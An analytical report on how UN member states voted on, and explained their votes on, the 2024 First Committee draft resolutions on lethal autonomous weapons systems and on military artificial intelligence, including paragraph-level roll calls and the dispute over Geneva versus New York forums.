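# How states explained their votes on the 2024 UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI

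## What were the two draft resolutions, and how did states vote?

In November 2024 the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security, voted on two draft resolutions. A/C.1/79/L.77 (L.77) concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are broadly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states have no agreed definition. A/C.1/79/L.43 (L.43) concerned artificial intelligence in the military domain more generally. Both passed by large majorities, and in December the full Assembly adopted them as resolutions 79/62 and 79/239. In the committee, Russia and North Korea voted against both drafts, while China, India, Israel and Türkiye abstained on L.77 and supported L.43. Many delegations gave their reasons in short statements known as explanations of vote.

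### How the First Committee votes

All 193 UN member states can vote in the First Committee. The committee recommends drafts to the plenary, where the same states vote again some weeks later. Totals shift a little between the two votes because some delegations change position and others miss one of them.

A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states the way a treaty does, but it can start work within the UN by calling a meeting, asking the Secretary-General for a report or putting an item on the next session's agenda. Its preambular paragraphs (PP) give background and principles, and its operative paragraphs (OP) contain the requests and decisions. Delegations contest both because sponsors often carry wording over from one year's resolution to the next.

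Before the committee votes on a whole draft, any state may ask for a separate vote on whether to keep a single paragraph. A state that likes most of a text can therefore vote against one paragraph, lose that vote, and still support the draft. Israel and Argentina did this with one paragraph of L.43. An explanation of vote lets such a state put its objection on the record, so that nobody can later cite its yes vote as agreement with every line.

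The First Committee follows a fixed order, which its Chair described in October 2023: general statements, explanations before the vote, the vote itself, and explanations after it (verbatim record, UN General Assembly, *First Committee 25th meeting*, 2023). The committee takes drafts in thematic clusters, and a delegation explains its votes on a whole cluster in one speech of at most five minutes. It may also file a longer text online. Under rule 128 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, sponsors of a draft may make general statements but may not explain their votes on it. The United States and Türkiye both sponsored L.43, so neither could explain its vote on that draft, though both could explain their votes on L.77.

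Until 2024, a state could anonymously request a vote. According to the United Nations' press account of the meeting, *Prospect of Giving Machines Autonomy to Inflict Harm Raises Serious Moral Concerns*, Singapore's representative said that not even the Chair knew who had made a request. Singapore and South Africa proposed a draft decision, A/C.1/79/L.4, requiring the Chair to name the requesting states if any member asks. India replied that disclosure might stifle dissent, particularly from less powerful states, and Uruguay worried about small missions that handle delicate topics. The committee nevertheless adopted the decision without a vote on 17 October 2024, with immediate effect.

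The two AI-related drafts came up less than three weeks later. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*, a list by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, shows that Russia and Israel asked for votes on L.77, and that Russia, Iran and Israel asked for votes on L.43.

### The Geneva process

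States were already discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons deemed excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The discussions take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), on a mandate that the treaty's parties agreed in 2023. The parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single objecting party can block a decision. In the General Assembly, a majority is enough to pass a resolution, and every UN member takes part, whether or not it has joined the CCW. Much of the dispute over L.77 stemmed from these differences.

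### L.77: lethal autonomous weapons systems

Austria submitted draft resolution L.77 on 17 October 2024 with 15 co-sponsors, including Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Switzerland. Another 12 joined later. According to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, Austria's representative said the draft built on the 2023 resolution and responded to the Secretary-General's report. The 2023 resolution had requested that report, which collected the views of states and other organisations on autonomous weapons.

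The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has 16 preambular paragraphs (PPs) and 12 operative ones. In PP2 the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law (IHL, which governs conduct in armed conflict), human rights law and international criminal law. PP4 lists dangers such as an arms race, escalation and the spread of the weapons to non-state actors. The strictest sentence in the resolution is in PP6, where the Assembly states that any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL "must not be used". In PP14 it stresses the role of humans in the use of force.

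The resolution does not call for a treaty. The closest it comes is PP13, which notes the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a legally binding instrument on a "two-tier approach" that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Many states abstained on this paragraph, even though "notes" is one of the weakest verbs a drafter can use.

Most of the operative part concerns process. OP3 encourages all states to take part in the GGE, and OP4 calls on the group to complete its mandate "preferably by the end of 2025". The new element is in OP7 to OP11, where the Assembly decides to hold two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025. These are open to all member and observer states, international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross and civil society, including scientists and industry. To reassure the GGE in Geneva, the resolution specifies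 that the consultations should support the group's mandate and, if possible, follow one of its sessions, and OP8 invites the group's Chair to brief them.

States asked for separate votes on 19 of the 28 paragraphs. The committee results below come from the First Committee's report to the plenary, *General and complete disarmament* (UN General Assembly, 2024), and are listed as votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

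| L.77 paragraph | Content | Result | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP1 | Recalls resolution 78/241 of December 2023 | 146-1-9 | Russia |
| PP2 | International law applies, including human rights and criminal law | 142-1-11 | India |
| PP3 | Humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns | 146-0-10 | None |
| PP4 | Risks to global security and regional stability | 144-1-11 | India |
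| PP9 | Notes a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology | 146-2-7 | Belarus, Russia |
| PP10 | Acknowledges state-led conferences, including those in Vienna and Seoul | 147-5-5 | Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria |
| PP11 | Contributions of UN bodies, the Red Cross, civil society and industry | 145-0-11 | None |
| PP12 | The Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace | 145-0-11 | None |
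| PP13 | Notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument | 135-2-19 | Poland, Russia |
| PP15 | Inclusive discussion and the role of the General Assembly | 147-0-9 | None |
| OP1 | Appreciation for the Secretary-General's report | 143-1-12 | Israel |
| OP2 | Welcomes the submissions to that report | 145-0-9 | None |
| OP6 | Need for a comprehensive and inclusive approach | 148-0-8 | None |
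| OP7 | Convenes consultations in 2025 | 133-3-19 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
| OP8 | Invites the GGE Chair to brief them | 134-3-18 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
| OP9 | Two days in New York, open to all states and civil society | 131-4-20 | Belarus, Israel, Poland, Russia |
| OP10 | Secretary-General to support the consultations | 135-3-18 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
| OP11 | Consultations to follow a GGE meeting if possible | 134-3-18 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
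| OP12 | Item on the agenda of the next session | 144-2-9 | Belarus, Russia |

PP13 and the five paragraphs on the New York consultations received the least support. The paragraphs that nobody put to a vote include PP6 on unlawful weapons, PP14 on the role of humans, and OP3 to OP5, which back the work in Geneva.

### L.43: artificial intelligence in the military domain

The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea led the second draft. The original text, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), lists 22 sponsors, including France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Türkiye and Austria. By the day of the vote, the Dutch representative cited more than 60 sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

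L.43 is broader than L.77 and milder in its wording. It covers the whole life cycle of military AI, from pre-design to decommissioning, and excludes civilian uses. PP1 and OP1 affirm that international law applies, but only "to matters governed by it", and their list of applicable law omits international criminal law. PP7 mentions possible benefits, such as better protection of civilians, and PP8 then covers risks, including bias in datasets and algorithms. PP9 refers to safeguards that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force.

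The draft encourages states to hold exchanges on "responsible" military AI (OP5) and to share knowledge with developing countries on a voluntary basis (OP6), but it sets up no new meeting. Its main request, in OP7, is for the Secretary-General to gather states' views and report to the next session, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That phrase kept the new report from overlapping with the GGE's work. OP8 also invites views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

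| L.43 paragraph | Content | Result | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP1 | International law applies across the life cycle | 141-0-14 | None |
| PP2 | Responsible application of military AI | 146-2-8 | Iran, Russia |
| PP5 | Implications for peace, security and arms control | 146-0-10 | None |
| PP8 | Risks, including escalation and bias | 146-1-10 | Russia |
| PP9 | Safeguards, including human judgment and control | 146-2-9 | Iran, Russia |
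| PP14 | National, regional and global efforts | 147-0-10 | None |
| PP15 | Notes the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN declaration | 149-0-8 | None |
| OP1 | International law applies (operative version of PP1) | 142-0-15 | None |
| OP2 | Encourages efforts at all levels | 148-0-9 | None |
| OP5 | Exchanges on responsible application | 143-2-11 | Iran, Russia |
| OP6 | Bridging divides between countries | 143-2-10 | Iran, Russia |
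| OP7 | Secretary-General to seek states' views and report | 144-2-11 | Argentina, Israel |
| OP8 | Secretary-General to invite other organisations' views | 144-1-9 | Russia |

### The results

The table compares the votes on each draft as a whole with the 2023 committee vote on the first resolution about autonomous weapons.

| Vote | Result | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 1 November 2023 | 164-5-8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
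| L.77, committee, 5 November 2024 | 161-3-13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
| L.77, plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166-3-15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | The same 13, plus Fiji and Nicaragua |
| L.43, committee, 6 November 2024 | 165-2-6 | North Korea, Russia | Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
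| L.43, plenary, 24 December 2024 | 159-2-5 | Total only | Total only |

The names of states in the plenary vote on L.77 come from the UN voting record for the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). For L.43, Reaching Critical Will gives only the plenary vote total, without naming states.

L.43 reached the plenary three weeks after L.77, probably because it had budget implications and L.77 had none. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that on 2 December the Assembly put off five texts until its budget committee had considered them, but does not name them. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee* (2024) identifies exactly five drafts with budget implications, including L.43.

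The United States, France, the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea voted for both drafts in the committee. China, India, Israel and Türkiye voted for L.43 in the committee but abstained on L.77 in both the committee and the plenary. Russia opposed both drafts throughout the committee stage and L.77 again in the plenary.

Opposition to the resolution on autonomous weapons shrank between 2023 and 2024, while abstentions grew. India moved from no to abstention, North Korea from abstention to no, and Mali and Niger from no to yes. The largest shift was in eastern Europe, where several states that had supported the 2023 text abstained in 2024. The region's abstainers in 2024 were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. All six are wary of Russia or at war with it, yet they did not join Austria in supporting a resolution that Russia opposed.

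### How to read a separate vote

The first preambular paragraph (PP1) of L.77 does little more than recall resolution 78/241, the text on autonomous weapons that the Assembly had adopted a year earlier. A vote against it is therefore an objection to using that resolution as a basis for later ones. The committee kept the paragraph by 146 votes to 1, with 9 abstentions, and Russia cast the only vote against. Belarus and North Korea abstained, though they later voted against the whole draft. India, which had voted against the 2023 draft in committee, voted to keep the paragraph.

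Only 156 states voted on PP1, while 177 voted on the whole draft, so the gap of 15 yes votes between the two does not mean that 15 states disliked the paragraph. Armenia, Rwanda and Zambia, for instance, supported the whole draft but did not vote on PP1. Abstentions can also mislead. Fiji abstained on every contested paragraph of both drafts and then voted for both drafts in the committee, which is better evidence of its delegation's instructions than of its view on any particular line.

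The United States abstained on PP13 of L.77, which concerns the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, and supported every other contested paragraph of that draft. India voted against PP2 and PP4 of L.77 and abstained on PP1 and OP1 of L.43, so its reservations about the legal language extended to L.43, even though it supported that draft. North Korea took no part in the paragraph votes on L.43 and then voted against the whole draft, so the roll calls don't show what it objected to.

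### Where the explanations are

Roll calls don't record states' reasons for their votes. The fullest official source for those reasons is the committee's verbatim records, which print speeches in English or in translation. The committee voted on L.77 at its 30th meeting and on L.43 at its 31st, so the records to start with are A/C.1/79/PV.30 and PV.31. Governments also publish some of their own statements, as Russia's foreign ministry did with its explanation on L.77. The UN's press accounts of the two meetings are less useful because they summarise general statements and omit the explanations of vote on these drafts.

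Reaching Critical Will's index of speakers lists them by name only. For L.77, it lists Iran, Pakistan, South Africa, the United States (on behalf of a group of states), France, India, Egypt, China, Türkiye and Israel. For L.43, it lists Iran (twice), Cuba, Mexico, Algeria, Egypt, Argentina, Israel and Russia. The index omits Russia from the entry for L.77, despite Russia's published statement, and the Netherlands from the general statements on L.43, although the Dutch representative introduced the draft.

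Five of the ten speakers listed for L.77 had voted for that draft, and six of the eight states listed for L.43 had voted for that one. The explanations of vote therefore mostly record qualified support. Outright opponents are harder to trace because Belarus and North Korea appear on neither list. Poland, which voted against six paragraphs of L.77, is also missing from both lists, though it may have belonged to the group for which the United States spoke.

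## Should autonomous weapons be discussed in Geneva or New York?

The least popular paragraph in L.77 was OP9, which provided for a two-day meeting on autonomous weapons in New York and specified who could attend. Russia and India argued that the subject already had a forum in Geneva, the GGE, and that a second one would damage or duplicate its work. Campaigners wanted a forum where every state could speak and no single state could stop the discussion.

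### The votes on the New York meeting

OP7 convened the meeting to discuss the full range of views in the Secretary-General's report, including proposals the GGE might not yet have examined in detail. It also required "full complementarity" with the GGE.

The next four paragraphs cover the briefing by the GGE's Chair (OP8), the meeting's venue, length and open attendance (OP9), the Secretary-General's support (OP10) and the meeting's timing after a GGE session (OP11). The Assembly did not ask for a decision, recommendation or summary from the meeting.

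The table breaks down the committee votes, based on the roll calls in the United Nations report on the session. States not listed in the table either voted for these paragraphs or did not vote.

| State | OP7 | OP8 | OP9 | OP10 | OP11 | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, Russia | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Poland | No | No | No | No | No | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
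| India | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China, Estonia, Iran, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Canada, Czechia, Fiji, Republic of Korea, Singapore, South Africa | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
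| Italy, Slovenia | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt, France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 133-3-19 | 134-3-18 | 131-4-20 | 135-3-18 | 134-3-18 | 161-3-13 |

The meeting in New York was the only contested element that won no support from the sixteen states that opposed the whole draft or abstained on it. None of them voted for OP7 or OP9, the paragraphs on the meeting, but every other contested paragraph won at least one yes vote from the group. India, for instance, voted to keep PP13, on the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty. The meeting may not have been the reason for every abstention, since China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on all 19 contested paragraphs and gave no sign of which ones mattered to them.

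Several of these states did not object to the Assembly discussing autonomous weapons in its ordinary sessions. India, Israel, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic states all voted for OP12, which put the subject on the next session's agenda.

Laos and Viet Nam voted on OP6 and OP12 but on none of the five paragraphs in between, and then supported the draft as a whole. Not voting can be a quiet way to express a reservation, but the roll call doesn't show whether Laos and Viet Nam meant it that way.

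Poland almost certainly switched from opposing six paragraphs in committee to abstaining on them in the December plenary. The totals from Reaching Critical Will don't show how Poland voted, but the five paragraphs and PP13 each had one fewer vote against and one more abstention than in committee. No other paragraph changed in this way, and these six are exactly the ones Poland had opposed.

### The case for staying in Geneva

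Russia made the most detailed argument against the meeting. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), its delegate accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the GGE by launching a parallel track "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity". Russia considered the CCW the only optimal forum, citing 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states had endorsed by consensus and the outcome document of the treaty's 2021 review conference.

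Russia said the GGE already includes the key states that research and use the technology, and balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. States outside the CCW and interested organisations can also take part, so Russia saw no "added value" in OP9. It also warned that talks at another venue could make it harder for the CCW's parties to narrow their differences, but didn't explain how two days of informal talks would have that effect.

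The point about key states is sound for the largest military powers, since China, India, Russia and the United States all take part in the CCW. Russia is also right that states outside the treaty can attend, and OP3 of L.77 encourages them to consider taking part in the GGE as observers. But the group doesn't need observers' consensus, and a right to attend is of limited use to a government that can't spare a delegation. PP16 touches on this problem by mentioning support for developing countries' participation.

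Russia had defended the GGE in similar terms in 2023. According to the UN verbatim record, its delegate wanted the group to continue its work on the basis of its discussion mandate, agreed agenda and consensus. Because the group decides by consensus, Russia can block decisions in Geneva, which it can't do in the General Assembly.

Russia also objected to L.77's alternation between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which it said could create legal uncertainty while the GGE was trying to agree on what the category covers. It opposed "artificial deadlines" as well. OP4 of L.77 sets the GGE a target date, but no state, including Russia, put that paragraph to a separate vote.

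India also preferred Geneva but objected to less of the text. *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024) describes the GGE as already addressing the full range of concerns comprehensively and inclusively. India said it abstained on OP7 and OP9 because parallel mandates duplicate "efforts and resources". It wanted states to build on the GGE's work, particularly on definitions. It voted against PP4, on risks to security, partly because it thought widening the discussion beyond lethal autonomous weapons would be counterproductive.

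Although India would not endorse the meeting, it voted to have the GGE Chair brief the meeting, to have the Secretary-General support it and to hold it after a GGE session. A year earlier, India had voted in committee against the first resolution on autonomous weapons, even though that text set up no meeting in New York. In its 2024 explanation, India did not say why it took a softer position on a text that went further.

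In October 2024, before the vote, China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" in a general statement, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024). China welcomed the GGE's progress and hoped for consensus there on definition, characterisation and scope. It did not argue against consultations in New York, so the statement explains a preference for Geneva better than it explains the abstentions.

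Israel abstained on OP7 and voted against OP9, while Italy and Slovenia voted for OP7 and abstained on OP9. OP9 adds New York, the two-day length and full participation by civil society and industry to the basic decision in OP7, and the votes don't show which of these additions made the three states less favourable. Iran, Türkiye and South Africa abstained on both paragraphs. All three spoke to explain their votes, as did Israel, but their votes alone don't establish whether they agreed with Russia about the GGE.

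In eastern Europe, Romania and Ukraine withheld support from only six of the 19 contested paragraphs: PP13 and the five on the New York meeting. Estonia and Latvia withheld support from the same six and abstained on OP1, which expresses appreciation for the Secretary-General's report. Lithuania did likewise and abstained on three more. These countries' reservations therefore centred on the treaty and the meeting, though it is unclear which weighed more. For Czechia and Singapore, the meeting seems to have weighed more, since they voted to keep PP13 but abstained on all five paragraphs about New York.

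Although Russia objected to parallel tracks on autonomous weapons, it voted against merging two working groups on an arms race in outer space. The committee approved the merger on the same day as the L.77 vote, by 168 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions. Nicaragua cast the other vote against. Egypt had presented the merger as a way to "avoid duplication", and Brazil had spoken of the burden two groups would place on states' budgets and staff, according to the United Nations.

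Russia had a reason for wanting to keep the two space groups apart. *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will (Acheson, 2024), reports that Russia considered the concept of "responsible behaviour", which one of the groups worked on, damaging. Russia also opposed civil society's participation in the process. Even so, its vote weakens the argument from duplication, because Russia was willing to accept two tracks when it disliked the terms of a single one.

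### The case for New York

Austria and its co-sponsors mainly used the resolution's text to answer the charge that it would rival the Geneva talks. OP7 includes language on complementarity, and PP7 calls the GGE's work valuable and credits it with "significant progress". OP2 notes a widely shared view that states should address autonomous weapons urgently, "in particular through" the GGE, and OP5 invites the CCW's parties to use the Secretary-General's report in Geneva. When introducing the draft, Austria's representative said it aimed to reflect the breadth of views that the Secretary-General had received.

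The positive argument for the Assembly is in PP15, which cites its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope". Scope matters because the GGE works under a treaty about weapons in armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots (2024), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told the committee in October that New York consultations could cover ethics, human rights law, international criminal law and uses outside armed conflict. The last of these would include police use.

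This contradicts India's view that the GGE already covers the full range of concerns, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes ethics and human rights as issues that "aren't the main focus" of the CCW talks. That is a complaint about emphasis, and a GGE with enough time and willing members could in principle address part of it.

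Campaigners also object that the CCW's consensus rule gives every state a veto. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), states had discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since May 2014 "with no substantive outcome", mainly because of this rule. It singled out India, Israel, Russia and the United States for exploiting the rule. "No substantive outcome" undervalues the 11 guiding principles and fits poorly with L.77's reference to "significant progress". But no one disputes how the consensus rule works, and three of the four named states declined to support OP9.

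Stop Killer Robots wanted a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The New York meeting was accessible to all, but it had no decisions to take, so the lack of a veto made little practical difference. Majority voting would matter only if states later asked the Assembly to open treaty negotiations.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted states to use the talks to lay the foundations for treaty negotiations. Acheson expected the talks to build momentum for a prohibition and described the resolution as an attempt to get the subject out of the "same stagnant debate" in the CCW. These hopes were close to what Russia feared, so Russia had some grounds for expecting the meeting to lead beyond Geneva, although L.77 gave the meeting no power to move the subject elsewhere.

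### Negotiations over the draft

Campaigners also thought the sponsors had conceded too much. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few "highly-militarised states" had demanded changes that significantly reduced the resolution's scope. Acheson blamed most of the nuclear-armed states for watering down the plan for consultations, and accused France, the United Kingdom and the United States of weakening the resolution.

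Neither quotes the wording that the sponsors supposedly dropped. L.77 never received a revision number, unlike drafts that sponsors rewrote during the session, such as L.61/Rev.1 on outer space. The committee voted on the text that Austria had submitted on 17 October, so any major concessions probably came before that date. The meeting's modest terms are consistent with the campaigners' account, but the sponsors could also have anticipated objections and written a cautious text from the start.

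The United States is the clearest case of a state that could support the draft despite reservations about where it might lead. It abstained on PP13 but voted for all five paragraphs on New York, then explained its vote on behalf of a group of states. It had already written in its submission to the Secretary-General's report that it "robustly engages" in multilateral discussions of autonomous weapons. It also strongly supported a role for international organisations and civil society in observing and contributing to those discussions, which OP9 offered.

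L.77 also left the GGE's mandate and consensus rule intact. A government that preferred Geneva could vote for two days of talks in New York without giving up its veto or committing to a treaty. If Acheson is right about the negotiations, the United States, the United Kingdom and France had helped to keep the resolution's demands that limited. France, the United Kingdom, Egypt and Pakistan also voted for all five paragraphs.

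### The consultations in May 2025

The consultations opened in New York on 12 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows that the opening speakers included the Secretary-General, International Committee of the Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, and Maritza Chan, who chaired the First Committee. The GGE's Chair briefed participants immediately after the opening, as OP8 had proposed, and an introduction to the Secretary-General's report followed.

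The main sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations, the five perspectives listed in OP6. Another session covered regional and global conferences on the subject. Russia had described the GGE's discussions as covering legal, technical and military aspects, so much of the programme was already familiar. Ethical and humanitarian concerns, which campaigners wanted states to examine more closely, had separate sessions.

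There was overlap in the background material too. The Secretary-General's report, which the UN General Assembly had before it in 2024, summarises states' views on definitions and characterisations, which India and China wanted the GGE to settle. The report also covers potential benefits of autonomous weapons, which gave Russia a chance to raise the advantages it accused the sponsors of neglecting.

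The programme supports India's point about duplication more than Russia's prediction of harm. Russia's prediction would have stronger support if a CCW party rejected a compromise in Geneva because it expected better terms from the Assembly. A later failure in Geneva alone would not prove Russia right, because talks there had already run for nine years when the Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in 2023.

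## Did states want new binding rules on autonomous weapons?

Draft resolution L.77 did not open treaty negotiations, so a vote for it is weak evidence that a state wanted a treaty. The separate vote on preambular paragraph 13, which notes the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, is better evidence. The committee kept that paragraph by 135 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions. Two years later, around 100 countries backed binding rules at a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them.

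### The two-tier approach

The proposal behind PP13 comes from *A New Agenda for Peace*, a 2023 policy brief by Secretary-General António Guterres. The brief recommends prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also recommends regulating all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting their targets, where and for how long they operate, or the situations in which nobody can intervene.

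In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and Guterres urged states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument" (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). L.77 omitted that deadline. Its preambular paragraph 13 mentions only his calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations, and the draft's only target date, in operative paragraph 4, is for the Group of Governmental Experts to finish its work.

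The GGE had no mandate to negotiate a treaty either. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024), the CCW's parties had agreed to meet for up to 20 days across 2024 and 2025 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

No state contested preambular paragraph 6, which rules out weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law, so part of the first tier repeats what states already accept. States disagree over whether to identify such weapons in advance and ban them as a class, and whether the remaining weapons need their own rules.

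### Russia's case against new law

Russia opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons. In its explanation of vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that international law, including international humanitarian law, applies fully to these weapons and does not need to be modernised or adapted. It said states should implement their existing obligations in good faith. Russia opposed "artificial prohibitions" on developing or using the weapons and their underlying technologies, and offered only to continue discussions in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on how current law applies.

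Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants whatever the technology, and the second preambular paragraph of L.77 affirms that international humanitarian law applies. But a rule can apply to a weapon and still leave important questions open, such as how well a commander must understand a system before launching it, or whether someone must be able to call it off. The second tier is meant to settle such questions. Russia asserted that existing law was enough without discussing any of them.

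Russia also said that autonomous weapons can be much more effective than human operators and can reduce "the likelihood of errors and miscalculations", so a balanced text would cover their advantages. L.77 was a little more balanced than this suggests, since PP5 recognises that emerging technologies in general could help protect civilians in certain circumstances, but the draft doesn't credit autonomous weapons themselves with any benefit. Russia gave no figures or examples for its claim. Even if the claim is true of some systems, it is a better argument against banning them than against regulating them.

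Russia also complained of an "unwarranted emphasis" on ethics and human rights. It denied that the principles of humanity, public conscience and human rights law could by themselves justify banning a type of weapon. The references to humanity and public conscience echo the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the conduct of war since 1899 and keeps those principles in force where no specific rule applies. Campaigners for a treaty often invoke the clause, but the draft resolution, L.77, does not mention it, so Russia was responding here more to the campaigners than to the draft.

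Russia voted against PP9, which notes a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology, but only abstained on PP2, which lists human rights law among the law that applies to autonomous weapons.

### The two paragraphs only India opposed

India alone voted against PP2 (142-1-11) and PP4 (144-1-11). The Indian and Russian statements agree with the roll calls. India reported voting against both paragraphs in *India’s Explanation of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024). Russia listed ten paragraphs it had opposed, which did not include PP2 or PP4.

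India voted against PP2 because, it said, the First Committee does not deal with human rights or criminal law. It did not deny that those bodies of law could apply to autonomous weapons. In the same speech, India explained that it abstained on a paragraph of the draft resolution on the Arms Trade Treaty because the wording, taken from another Assembly resolution, did not strictly fall within the committee's purview. Its vote against PP2 therefore looks like part of a general effort to keep the committee to its remit.

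India objected to widening the discussion beyond lethal autonomous weapons and to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement", but did not name the concepts. PP4 refers to "autonomous weapon systems" without the word "lethal", which is probably part of what India meant. India did not dispute any of the security risks listed in PP4.

### "Lethal" and other definitions

The GGE's title refers to *lethal* autonomous weapons systems. L.77 uses that term in its title, and elsewhere mostly when it refers to the GGE or the Secretary-General's report. Its paragraphs on applicable law, security risks and a binding instrument omit "lethal". Russia objected to the inconsistency, but the pattern suggests that the sponsors wanted to respect the GGE's title without limiting the wider debate to lethal systems.

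A treaty that omitted the word "lethal" could more easily cover systems that attack equipment or injure people without killing them. The word is also hard to use as a legal test, because the same munition can destroy an empty vehicle or one with its crew inside. However, a state negotiating limits has good reason to want to know which of its systems the limits would affect, and many armed forces already have air defences that can engage incoming missiles automatically.

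India's votes don't follow the wording consistently. PP13 also refers to "autonomous weapons systems", and India voted to keep it.

China goes much further in narrowing the category. In a position paper for the GGE in 2018, it gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

- They carry a payload sufficient to kill.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout the task.
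- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations.

If a ban applied only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would cover very little that an armed force might want, since few commanders have a use for a weapon they can't stop. It would not cover an attack drone that selects its own targets if the operator could recall it.

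### China, the United States and other states

This definition helps to explain how China could both favour a treaty and abstain on PP13. In October 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that weapons should remain under human control and that it was necessary to negotiate a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". It did not say what those conditions were, so the position commits China to little. By contrast, China supported an early start to treaty negotiations on weapons in outer space, according to the United Nations.

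The United States and Türkiye also abstained on PP13. Israel abstained on the draft as a whole and, like the United States, openly opposed binding rules in 2026. These votes don't show that any of the three governments shared Russia's legal argument. A state can think existing law is incomplete and still prefer a political declaration or national policy to a treaty.

Russia and Poland cast the two votes against PP13, and Romania, Ukraine and the Baltic states also declined to support it. Poland and those five countries plausibly did not want to give up a technology that might offset Russia's larger army, but the roll call can't confirm this.

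Pakistan and Egypt voted for L.77. Pakistan, one of the earliest supporters of a treaty, has called for a ban since 2013. Egypt had explained its reasoning after voting for the 2023 resolution. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Egypt's delegate said that no algorithm should have complete control over whether people are killed or hurt. Egypt wanted to preserve human responsibility and accountability for lethal force, whatever the weapon.

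Egypt's argument is a good answer to Russia's point about errors, because a machine might make fewer mistakes than a soldier and still leave nobody clearly responsible for the ones it does make.

### Conferences and the next agenda

PP10 drew the most votes against of any paragraph, with 147 states in favour, 5 against and 5 abstaining. It acknowledges the contribution of conferences held in the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Austria and the Republic of Korea between December 2023 and September 2024. Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria voted against it. Russia said only that it strongly disagreed with the content, but the conferences took place outside the CCW, so its objection to parallel discussions would also apply to them. Despite the five votes against, PP10 won more support than any paragraph except OP6, which received 148 votes.

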